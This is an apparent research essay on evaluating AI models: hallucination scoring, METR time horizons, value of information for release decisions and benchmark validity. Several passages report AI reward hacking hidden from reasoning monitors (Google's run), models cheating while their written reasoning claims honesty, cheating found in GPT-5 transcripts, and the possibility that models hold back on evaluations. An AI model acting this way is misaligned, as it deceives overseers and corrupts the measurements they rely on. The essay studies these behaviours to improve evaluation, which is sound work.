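A similar trade-off arises when a model doesn't know a fact. If it guesses, it will sometimes be right, but it will also give more false answers. AA-Omniscience, a test of 3,000 factual questions, measures these effects separately as accuracy and hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers, as opposed to refusals to answer, among the questions the model failed to answer correctly. In its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%.

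Suppose a model gets 50% of the questions right and 10% wrong, and declines the rest. The evaluator then tells it to answer everything, and it guesses correctly on a fifth of the questions it had declined. The last row describes a different, more knowledgeable model.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Points out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model may decline | 50% | 10% | 40% | 20% | 9.0 |
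| Same model must answer | 58% | 42% | 0% | 100% | 5.8 |
| More knowledgeable model | 90% | 8% | 2% | 80% | 10.0 |

Forcing the model to answer raises accuracy by 8 points but also produces four times as many false answers. The increase in false answers shows up in the two-part score but not in accuracy alone.

The hallucination rate can also mislead on its own. The more knowledgeable model gives fewer false answers than the cautious one (8% against 10%), but its hallucination rate is four times as high because it has so few questions left to decline. An evaluator who cares how often users will see a false answer should also report wrong answers as a share of all questions. Ulurmak and Kurban similarly recommend reporting capability and safety separately, side by side, and reporting how much each defence reduces usefulness.

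### Google's example of hidden shortcuts

A measure can also improve because the model has learned to hide the behaviour. In training, models sometimes take shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, a practice called reward hacking. Developers can look for it by reading the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, unconnected with any released model, in which the training process could see and penalise that reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

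- The frequency of words related to hacking in the model's reasoning fell by 61%.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

An evaluator who counted only the words would have reported a large improvement. But if the features track the number of hacks, the model was hacking more often and concealing far more of its hacks. For every 100 hacks at the start of training, there were 126 by the end. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80.

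Google also did a comparison run in which the training process had no access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in the other run. However, there was only one small run of each kind.

A model's written reasoning may be misleading even if training doesn't penalise that reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models trained with a different penalty, for straying too far from their original behaviour. They learned to cheat while their written reasoning described solving the problem honestly. A stress test for shortcuts should therefore examine the solutions as well as the reasoning.

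### Which stress test to run first

There are far more possible pairs of capabilities than an evaluator can test. These criteria, in order, are a reasonable way to choose:

| Criterion | What to ask | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible mechanism | How would improving one side harm the other? | Controlled experiments, mostly on small models |
| Recent change in training | Has the developer just changed something that could set off the mechanism? | Indirect evidence that training can move both sides by large amounts |
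| Large unexplained residual | Does the model do much worse on one side than its other scores predict? | Weak, because many residuals come from noise or wrong data |
| Serious harm | What happens if the weaker side fails in use? | Judgement |
| Low cost | Can existing items and automatic marking do the job? | Costs are measurable, but their weight is a judgement |

An evaluator needs a mechanism first to know what to change and what to measure. Given Google's result, for example, an evaluator might check for silent shortcuts whenever a developer lets training penalise written reasoning. Most mechanisms are still informal arguments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Such measurements could eventually replace some of these informal arguments.

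The order is a judgement, since none of these experiments compares how many trade-offs different orders would find. Suppose a developer has just added a lot of reinforcement learning on programming tasks. One stress test looks for shortcuts in the model's programs, and another checks whether the model still follows formatting instructions after long reasoning. Both have a plausible mechanism and follow a recent change, and neither has a notable residual. The test for shortcuts should come first because hidden faults in software can do more harm. If the formatting test takes few resources, the evaluator can run it as well. Where failure could be catastrophic, a test may deserve priority even if the mechanism is speculative.

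### Lasting and passing trade-offs

One objection is that trade-offs often disappear with better training or more compute, so a test may only document a temporary flaw. The format reward and LoRA both support it. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

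A temporary flaw still affects the people who use the model now. To find out whether it is temporary, the evaluator can repeat the same controlled test at several effort levels and on each new release. Suppose a safeguard lowers the share of programming tasks solved by the following number of points, measured on 400 tasks each time:

| Effort level | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
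| Low | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| High | 8 | 3 | 0 |

By the third release, the trade-off has disappeared at high effort but hardly changed at low effort, so customers who choose the cheaper setting still face it. Averaging the two levels would make the problem look half solved at both.

The evaluator should not draw strong conclusions from a single change between releases. If each figure has a standard error of 2.3 points, the difference between two releases has a standard error of about 3.3. The fall from 8 to 3 could therefore be noise, while the fall from 8 to 0 probably isn't.

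To tell whether a trade-off between safety and programming ability has gone away, the evaluator has to compare the new model with and without its safeguard. A new release can score higher than the old one on both even if its safeguard still reduces the number of tasks it solves by as much as before.

Rising scores can also make an unchanged trade-off harder to detect. A safeguard that lowers a model's pass rate from 90% to 80% reduces its ability on those items by 0.81 logits. The same reduction would lower a stronger model's pass rate only from 99% to 97.8%, a difference that a 400-item test might miss. Before concluding that the trade-off has disappeared, the evaluator should repeat the test on items hard enough for the new model to fail about half of them.

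## Weighing a test by the decision it informs

A test can't improve a developer's decision to release a model if the developer would release it whatever the result. Such a test may not be worth running, even if it is precise, new and well matched to the leading models. Decision theory measures how much a test could improve a decision by its value of information, which is how much better someone can expect to do by acting after seeing the result instead of before.

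### The value of information

In terms of losses,

value of information = expected loss of the best action now − expected loss when acting on the result

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has a dangerous capability. Releasing a dangerous model would cause a loss of 100 units, withholding a safe one would cause a loss of 10, and the other two outcomes would cause no loss. Without a test, the expected loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20 from releasing the model and 0.8 × 10 = 8 from withholding it, so the developer should withhold it.

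Now suppose a test raises an alarm for 90% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and for 10% of safe ones (its false alarm rate). The developer withholds the model after an alarm and releases it otherwise. Two kinds of mistake remain:

- Releasing a dangerous model that raised no alarm, with an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2.0
- Withholding a safe model that raised one, with an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.8

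The expected loss falls from 8 to 2.8, so the test is worth 5.2 units. The same test can be worthless to a developer who starts with a different estimate of the danger:

| Chance of danger before the test | Best action without the test | Expected loss without it | Expected loss with it | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5% | Release | 5.0 | 1.45 | 3.55 |
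| 20% | Withhold | 8.0 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 60% | Withhold | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

With these losses, releasing is the better choice whenever the chance of danger is below about 9%. A developer who puts that chance at 1% before the test should release even after an alarm, because the chance would rise only to 8%. One who starts at 60% should withhold even without an alarm, because the chance would still be 14%.

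The test's sensitivity matters just as much. At a 20% chance of danger, a test with 60% sensitivity and the same false alarm rate has no value, because the absence of an alarm lowers the chance of danger only to 10%, which is not enough to improve the decision. An evaluator who considered only expected information gain might still choose this test, because it does reduce uncertainty.

In practice, nobody knows a test's sensitivity precisely, because few models with a confirmed dangerous capability are available to try it on. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also warns that capable models may hold back on evaluations. If that lowered the sensitivity from 90% to 60%, the test in this example would lose all its value.

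### Why rule-out evaluations lose their value first

A test can't inform this decision if every model is certain to pass it or every model is certain to fail it. Rule-out evaluations, which treat failure as evidence that a model lacks a capability, stop being informative early. A test ranks the leading models best when they pass about half its items, but by then they can already do some of the tasks that they were supposed to fail if they lacked the capability.

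In a rule-out evaluation, a model raises concern if it completes the tasks. Suppose 99% of dangerous models can complete them. Few harmless models can at first, but more succeed as general ability rises.

| Harmless models that complete the tasks | Chance of danger after a model completes them | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71% | 7.0 |
| 50% | 33% | 3.8 |
| 90% | 22% | 0.6 |
| 100% | 20% | 0 |

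By the third row, completing the tasks barely changes the developer's initial 20% estimate of danger. So passing a saturated test doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. A failure would still be very reassuring, but almost no model fails any more.

Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its safety policy called for stricter safeguards, known as ASL-4, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic's tests had ruled this out for earlier models, but Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests' range. The company then asked 16 of its researchers whether the model met the threshold, and they said no.

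Even if 16 randomly chosen people all gave the same answer, up to 17% of their colleagues could disagree, at 95% confidence. A bigger problem is probably that the respondents could all be wrong for the same reason, since they worked for the company that wanted to release the model and had probably seen many of the same successes and failures. The survey's value also depends on how often such a panel would recognise a model that had crossed the threshold, which is unknown. With the losses above and a 10% false alarm rate, the panel would have to recognise more than 64% of such models for its answer to have any value.

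### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's suite of software tasks was one of the best-known public attempts to put an upper limit on what models can do unaided. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled contractors attempt each task against the clock. The geometric mean of their successful times is the task's length. If there is no reliable time, METR uses an estimate.
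2. The model attempts each task about six times, and software scores the results. Reviewers then check for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, P, to the task's length, t:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon at 50% success, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula with the logarithm of human time in place of estimated difficulty. The horizon for any other success rate q is

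h · (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which roughly matches Opus 4.6, the horizon is 1.2 hours at 80% success and about 470 hours at 10%. Someone who wants to delegate work needs the 80% horizon, while someone worried about misuse may care more about the 10% horizon, since an attacker can try many times and needs only one success. However, the 470-hour figure is an extreme extrapolation, because no task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours.

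### Running out of long tasks

According to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, and the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The upper end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its time-horizon estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

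The improvement lasted about a month. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time. Most of the other tasks were too easy to narrow the interval much. Opus 4.6 passed 98% of attempts at the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes, so together those tasks contributed about as much Fisher information as six tasks it had an even chance of solving.

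The interval for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. With five tasks, the standard error of a 50% success rate is 22 percentage points.

The two ends of the Mythos interval differ by a factor of 6.5. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals almost 11 months of progress. A decision that depends on ruling out a capability has to consider the upper end of 55 hours, which is more than a work week.

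Longer tasks are expensive to add. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours takes 3,200 hours of skilled work and could easily cost more than $1 million. Many attempts also fail and so give no completion time. Even with enough money, long tasks take time to build, and models keep improving in the meantime. METR and Epoch AI developed a set of long programming tasks called MirrorCode, and models seem to have partly saturated it before it was finished.

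### How much the analysis matters

Because so few tasks are near the upper limit, the estimate depends heavily on the assumptions behind the curve. In March 2026, METR tested the effect of several changes, without which Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | Opus 4.6 falls to 9 hours |
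| Use only the tasks that METR keeps private | Opus 4.6 falls to 7.2 hours |
| Fit other reasonable curves | Recent models fall by up to 35% |
| Cap task lengths at 8 hours | Recent models fall by 10–15% |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | Leading models fall by about 30%, but possibly by anything from 0 to 60% |

The first result looks paradoxical, because giving the model more successes lowers its horizon. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope gently. Replacing them with successes makes the curve steeper, so it falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

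The second result comes almost entirely from a few public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate, but the estimate still changed by 40% because of so few tasks.

Errors in task length are large enough to matter. METR calculates that 80% of its estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the true value. The longest recorded lengths are probably too long, because the highest values in noisy data tend to be overestimates, and this inflates the time horizons of the strongest models.

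Other corrections raise the horizons. METR's averages leave out the attempts in which people failed. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included them in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the horizons rose by 28–47%. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The growth rate is more robust. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried, because if every task length is wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon shifts by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate could still be wrong if stronger engineers attempted the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check whether they did. It also depends on which tasks are in the suite. When METR moved to the larger suite, the doubling time since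 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because GPT-4's estimates went down and GPT-5's went up.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) question whether equal steps on the time-horizon scale represent equal progress. METR assumed that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that assumption with a flexible curve shared by all models, which predicted held-out results better. They found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They recommend publishing the curve alongside the horizons, especially as task suites grow to include longer tasks.

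Other critics objected that METR's intervals were so wide that they overlapped for models with obviously different abilities, and that its chart cut off the top of the interval for Opus 4.6. A METR researcher replied that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. All the models share those tasks, so differences between models are usually significant even when their intervals overlap. That is a good answer for ranking models, but not for ruling out a danger, which depends on one model's absolute level of ability. The researcher agreed that the suite could not accurately measure the horizon of Opus 4.6.

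### The November 2026 suite

METR published results from a new suite in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the evidence from public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two additions, tasks that should take people far longer than anything in the original suite and more open-ended tasks that require the kind of judgement AI research involves.

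*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks with checkable answers that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff did not find any of the model-designed evaluations useful.

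The longer tasks let the suite measure stronger models, but most of their human times are estimates, as Faisal notes. If these are as noisy as the estimates in the old suite, a task listed at 40 hours could easily take anywhere from 10 to 160. Averaging over many tasks reduces random errors but doesn't correct any shared tendency to overestimate. There are also few judgement tasks, so it is hard to predict how quickly models will improve on them.

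At the reported growth rate, time horizons become ten times as long in a year. Timing specialists on 50 tasks long enough to keep up would then take 32,000 hours of their work instead of 3,200. Time horizon may also stop being a meaningful measure. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that a one-hour debugging task is nearly impossible to divide among several people, while a month-long project splits into parts quite easily. If very long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, a model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because breaking a large project into independent parts is itself a long task.

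Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a different criticism, that the horizons are a poor guide to performance on real work. Using internal data from OpenAI and Google, Naam puts the horizon for 80% success at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and about 9 minutes for Google. Extrapolations of METR's chart give horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Those extrapolations infer horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. But OpenAI's own report also supports the criticism. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and those tasks are far shorter than a work week.

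METR had already acknowledged much of this. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and their lengths reflect the time needed by a new hire or contractor, who lacks an established employee's background knowledge. METR also reports that models do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. This is a serious weakness for predicting how much work AI will replace, but less serious for ruling out a danger, because a model that fails a clean version of a task will probably fail the messy one too.

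The judgement tasks can't rule out every danger related to AI research either. A model that can't choose a good research direction probably can't replace a research team, but it might still make that team much faster. METR published evidence of such a speedup in the same month.

### When no benchmark can give an upper bound

The main alternatives to benchmarks are uplift studies, expert judgement and outside assessment. They differ greatly in speed, and delay reduces their value. Suppose the loss of 10 from withholding a safe model builds up evenly over the 20 weeks until its successor arrives. In the release example, there is a 72% chance that the model is safe and the test clears it, so each week of testing reduces the test's expected value by 0.72 × 10/20 = 0.36 units. The test worth 5.2 units would lose all its value if it took more than about 14 weeks.

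A fast, crude method can therefore be worth more than a slow, accurate one. A 12-week study as accurate as that test would be worth only 0.9 units, while a one-day survey with 70% sensitivity and the same false alarm rate would be worth about 1.2. The survey would be worth nothing if its sensitivity were 60%.

| Method | Delay | Main cost | What it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift study | Often months | Recruiting people and running a controlled trial | Safeguards on models already in use, and on later ones |
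| Staff survey | Probably days | A little staff time | The release now under consideration |
| Expert grading of real work | Depends on the tasks | Experts' time | Whether to trust a model with that kind of work |
| Outside assessment | Months | Deep access to confidential information | Whether a company has crossed a threshold in its own policy |

Uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without AI, come closest to measuring real effects, but they have become harder to run. METR's early trial found that AI slowed down experienced open-source developers. In a follow-up, newer models appeared to speed them up, but METR now considers the method unreliable. Some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to accelerate, so the true speedup was probably larger than measured. Many also run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task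 hard to interpret. A study that understates the effect of AI is especially weak evidence for ruling out a danger.

Some results of a slow study also stay useful longer than others. If last year's model gave people dangerous help, this year's probably does too unless its developer has added safeguards. A finding that last year's model gave no such help is weak evidence that a stronger one won't.

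Experts can also judge models by their work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such a test can still find failures when benchmarks no longer do. But it covers only one organisation's work, and a model that falls short of an employee standard could still be dangerous.

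Outside assessment lets independent experts see evidence that the public can't. METR staff spent several months studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress accelerated 1.9-fold. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain but had no decisive evidence.

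This assessment bears on a commitment in Anthropic's policy, which has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and that AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic had told investors that it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, concludes from the published report that Anthropic already has.

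The published figures leave more doubt than that. The interval is centred almost exactly on the threshold, so by itself it gives roughly an even chance that progress has more than doubled. METR's comparison period may also differ from the one in the policy. The assessors saw more than these figures, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The assessment can still influence decisions because METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

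A developer who can't rule out a danger can also act as if it were present. Suppose that releasing the model with strict safeguards causes a loss of 3 units if the model is safe and 10 if it is dangerous. Without any test, the expected loss is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4, compared with 8 for withholding the model. The original test would still reduce the expected loss to 2.8, but its value falls from 5.2 units to 1.6. The better the available safeguards, the less a developer should spend on testing whether they are necessary.

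## Ranking the candidates and replacing a suite

Once an evaluator knows which decision a test has to inform, a short procedure can rank the candidates:

1. Name the decision, its deadline and the results that would change it.
2. Check that each candidate measures what its designers intended, and repair or discard those that don't.
3. Pilot the rest on a few recent models, including the leaders.
4. Estimate how well each test separates the models, how long it will keep doing so, how much of its result existing scores already predict, and what it costs.
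5. Choose the best one.
6. Treat the chosen test as an existing one and estimate the others again before choosing a second.

Step 6 is needed because two candidates can both look new beside the existing tests and still duplicate each other.

### Four invented candidates

Suppose a software company will choose a model every quarter for the next year and expects to test ten models in that time. Four candidate evaluations have passed the validity check, and the company has piloted them on 12 recent models of similar strength. The spread is the standard deviation of those 12 models' scores, projected to the full test.

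| Candidate | Items | Average score | Spread (points) | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open mathematics problems | 60 | 3% | 2.5 | $20,000 |
| Repairs to large programs | 300 | 45% | 7.0 | $2,000 |
| Server administration | 250 | 55% | 7.5 | $2,500 |
| Judging product ideas | 50 | 50% | 7.2 | $100 |

For each test, the company calculates the new signal by subtracting R², the share of the variation that existing scores predict, from the test's reliability. It then multiplies the new signal by the fraction of the year for which the pass rate will stay between about 15% and 85%, assuming that models gain 2 logits a year and that all items have a discrimination of 1.

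| Candidate | Reliability | R² | New signal | Useful part of the year | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open mathematics problems | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Repairs to large programs | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Server administration | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Judging product ideas | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.03 |

The mathematics test is the hardest candidate, but it ranks far behind the winner. A typical model solves about two of the 60 problems, so most of the differences between models' scores are due to luck. The test will become useful in about ten months, and the company can reconsider it then. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report that the best overall score on *GDPx*, a real test of agents in 11 fields, is 12%, and that nearly every model scores exactly zero on the finance and legal tasks. Those two fields have a similar problem to the mathematics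 test and can't yet help anyone choose between models.

On the test of judging product ideas, noise alone would produce a spread of 7.1 points, and the observed spread is 7.2. If the small difference is real, the test would need about 5,400 questions to reach a reliability of 0.80. It still looks like the most novel test because existing scores predict none of its results, and dividing the product by the cost would rank it first because it costs so little. An evaluator should therefore set a minimum reliability, perhaps 0.5, before comparing value for money.

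The program repair test ranks first. Server administration has slightly more new signal, but it costs more and will become too easy sooner. Once the company adds the repair test to its existing scores, they predict 70% of the variation in server administration scores, up from 35%. Server administration's new signal falls from 0.47 to 0.12, and the product falls to 0.10. Testing ten models on it would cost another $25,000, so the company should probably save the money for the test that eventually replaces the repair test.

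Results from only 12 models give little reason to prefer either repairs or server administration over the other. An R² of 0.40 from a single correlation could plausibly reflect a true value anywhere from 0.01 to 0.78. The case against the other two tests is firmer because it depends mainly on pass rates and item counts. The product also leaves out how relevant each skill is to the company's work. If the company can put a price on choosing the wrong model, it should calculate the value of information instead.

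### The validity check

The check has to come before any estimate of difficulty, because faulty tasks often look hard. Shi and colleagues ran into this problem when building Harbor-Index, a compact set of difficult agent tasks. They started with 6,627 tasks and kept the 1,311 that three leading models solved in at most a third of 18 attempts. An AI auditor cut these to 307, and human reviewers cut them to just over 110. A senior panel picked 100, and 82 remained after the final round of repairs. The human reviewers found that about a third of the hardest candidates were broken. In four tasks, the grader waited for simulated events that never happened, so every attempt ran out of time.

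Graders can also be too lenient. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the code changes by recent AI agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Suppose a grader rejects a share m of correct answers and accepts a share f of wrong ones. A model whose true success rate is s will then score

observed score = s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f

If the grader rejects a share m of correct answers and accepts a share f of wrong ones, and these rates are the same for two models, the measured gap between the models is the true gap multiplied by 1 − m − f. With m = 5% and f = 20%, a true gap of 8 points becomes 6. Unequal error rates can create a gap between equally good models. If two models both succeed half the time, but the grader accepts 25% of one model's wrong answers and 15% of the other's, the first appears to lead by 5 points. An expert should therefore check a sample of passes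 and failures from each leading model.

Repeated runs reduce the luck in a model's answers, but they can't correct a grader that makes the same mistake every time.

Exposure of the test data is harder to detect. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had published descriptions of its tasks and had only 14 in the range that then mattered most. A developer could train on similar tasks, and each extra success would raise the pass rate in that range by about 7 percentage points. Private tasks reduce this risk, but *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues, 2026) notes that they also make an evaluation harder for outsiders to examine. One compromise is to publish a small sample of tasks of similar difficulty and keep the rest private.

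Evaluators need to review what a model did as well as its score, because it may have cheated. An automated review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The evaluator then has to decide how to count those attempts. If a model passes 60% of its attempts but cheats in a sixth of those passes, it scores 60% if cheating counts as success and 50% if it counts as failure. Leaving those attempts out gives 56%, which assumes that without cheating the model would have done as well on them as on the rest.

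Scores also depend on the harness, the software through which a model uses tools. Shi and colleagues estimated that the choice of model had 5.2 times as much effect as the choice of harness, but their comparison included models as weak as GPT-5-nano. The best and worst harnesses still differed by about 9 points, enough to reorder leading models that are only a few points apart.

Kan and colleagues report that safety filters lowered the overall scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and that Meta's Muse Wonder Full was the best available model for cybersecurity work. A blocked answer is a real limitation of the product for a customer, but it can hide a dangerous capability from someone trying to rule it out.

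### Effort settings

Most frontier systems let the user choose how much computation the model spends on a task. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, this setting can matter far more than the choice between leading models. Artificial Analysis published these results in October 2026:

| Model and effort | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 58 | $10.04 |
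| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum | 55 | $1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 |

Opus 5.5 scores 23 points higher at maximum effort than at low effort, while only 3 points separate the top three models at maximum effort. Opus 5.5 at low effort scores one point less than the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort.

The best choice therefore depends on the budget. Someone who will pay $10 a task might choose Opus 5.5, but at about a dollar a task, GPT-6.1 Sol leads Opus 5.5 by 20 points. An evaluator who compares models only at maximum effort will miss this, so a pilot should include the setting that users will choose. Maximum effort is the better starting point for ruling out a danger, because a low score at low effort shows little about what the model could do with more.

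### Intelligence Index version 5

Version 5 of the same index, released on 27 October 2026, changed the whole suite at once. It combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability.

| Test | Weight | Items | Change from version 4.3 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 15% | 91 | Kept | Claude Sonnet 5.5, Elo rating of 1812 |
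| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 5% | 657 | Kept | Gemini 4 Argon, 78% |
| GDP.pdf (questions about long documents) | 5% | 100 | Kept | Muse Wonder Full, 33% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real programs) | 15% | 132 | Added | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 10% | 66 | Kept | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 15% | 70 | Added | GPT-6 Astra, 63% |
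| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 10% | 40 | Revised and cut | GPT-6 Astra, 72% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 (facts) | 15% | 3,000 | Repaired | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 on a combined scale |
| HLE-Diamond (academic questions) | 10% | 1,000 | Replaced Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% |

Artificial Analysis also removed three tests: SciCode, the long-document test AA-LCR, and GDPval-AA, which is based on GDPval, OpenAI's test of knowledge work. Its list of removals doesn't include reasons, so saturation is only a plausible inference. Artificial Analysis now classes SciCode and AA-LCR as legacy tests but still runs GDPval-AA outside the index. Kan and colleagues separately criticize the original GDPval because OpenAI designed its tasks before agents were in common use.

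FrontierCode 2.0 has a clearer rationale. It grades whether a maintainer would merge a change, which addresses the lenient grading that METR found in SWE-bench Verified, and its tasks stay private to avoid contamination. But it separates the top models poorly. Opus 5.5 leads three others by 4 points, and the standard error of a single run of 132 tasks is 4.3 points. The test also came out on the same day as the index, so a test with almost no public track record makes up 15% of the index.

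Terminal-Bench-Science separates tiers of models much better than it separates the leaders. Haiku 5.5 scores 20%, and most open-weight models score below 10%. GPT-6 Astra leads Opus 5.5 by 63% to 59%, but a single run of 70 tasks has a standard error of 5.8 points. Three runs per task reduce the noise, but not enough to confirm that lead.

The physics test CritPt v2 has 70 problems. Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts, which makes the test look much harder. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scores 72% at high effort and Opus 5.5 scores 61% at maximum effort, a gap of 11 points. If both models solved all of the dropped problems, their scores on the full 70 would be about 84% and 78%, a gap of 6 points.

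Dropping the 30 easy problems that all seven leading models always solved saves time and money, but it doesn't separate those models any better, because the differences in how many problems they solved stay the same. It also increases the influence of the remaining problems. Giving 10% of the index to the remaining 40 has the same effect on gaps between the leaders as giving 17.5% to the full 70. For weaker models, the cut may discard useful problems, since some of those models would probably fail them.

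HLE-Diamond is a repaired version of Humanity's Last Exam from its developers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, who refined it to 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by about 4 points overall because it scores 58% on the knowledge questions and GPT-6 Astra scores 50%. Both score 78% on reasoning. With 500 questions in each half, the 8-point gap is unlikely to be sampling noise. The knowledge half may overlap with AA-Omniscience, which also tests facts, so an evaluator should check how correlated the two are before counting them as separate evidence.

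The changes to AA-Omniscience only slightly weaken comparisons with older results. Artificial Analysis removed saturated and public questions, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or wrong. Models scored 2 points lower on average, with a median drop of 0.6. Across the whole index, tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the weight. Keeping these private protects against leaked answers but won't stop saturation as models improve.

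The overall ranking is less certain than the published scores suggest. If the choice of items accounts for half the noise in a single run and repeated runs reduce the rest, the index has a standard error of about 1.2 points, even leaving out AA-Briefcase. Opus 5.5's one-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is too small to show which model is better. The lead also depends on the weights, which are a judgement about what matters. Moving HLE-Diamond's 10% weight to Terminal-Bench-Science would reduce the lead by about 0.8 points.

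Artificial Analysis emphasises that no model leads all nine tests. Opus 5.5 leads three, GPT-6 Astra leads two, and four other models lead one each. Luck could produce this apparent specialisation. If ten models were equally good and chance independently decided the leader of each test, six different models would lead at least one test on average.

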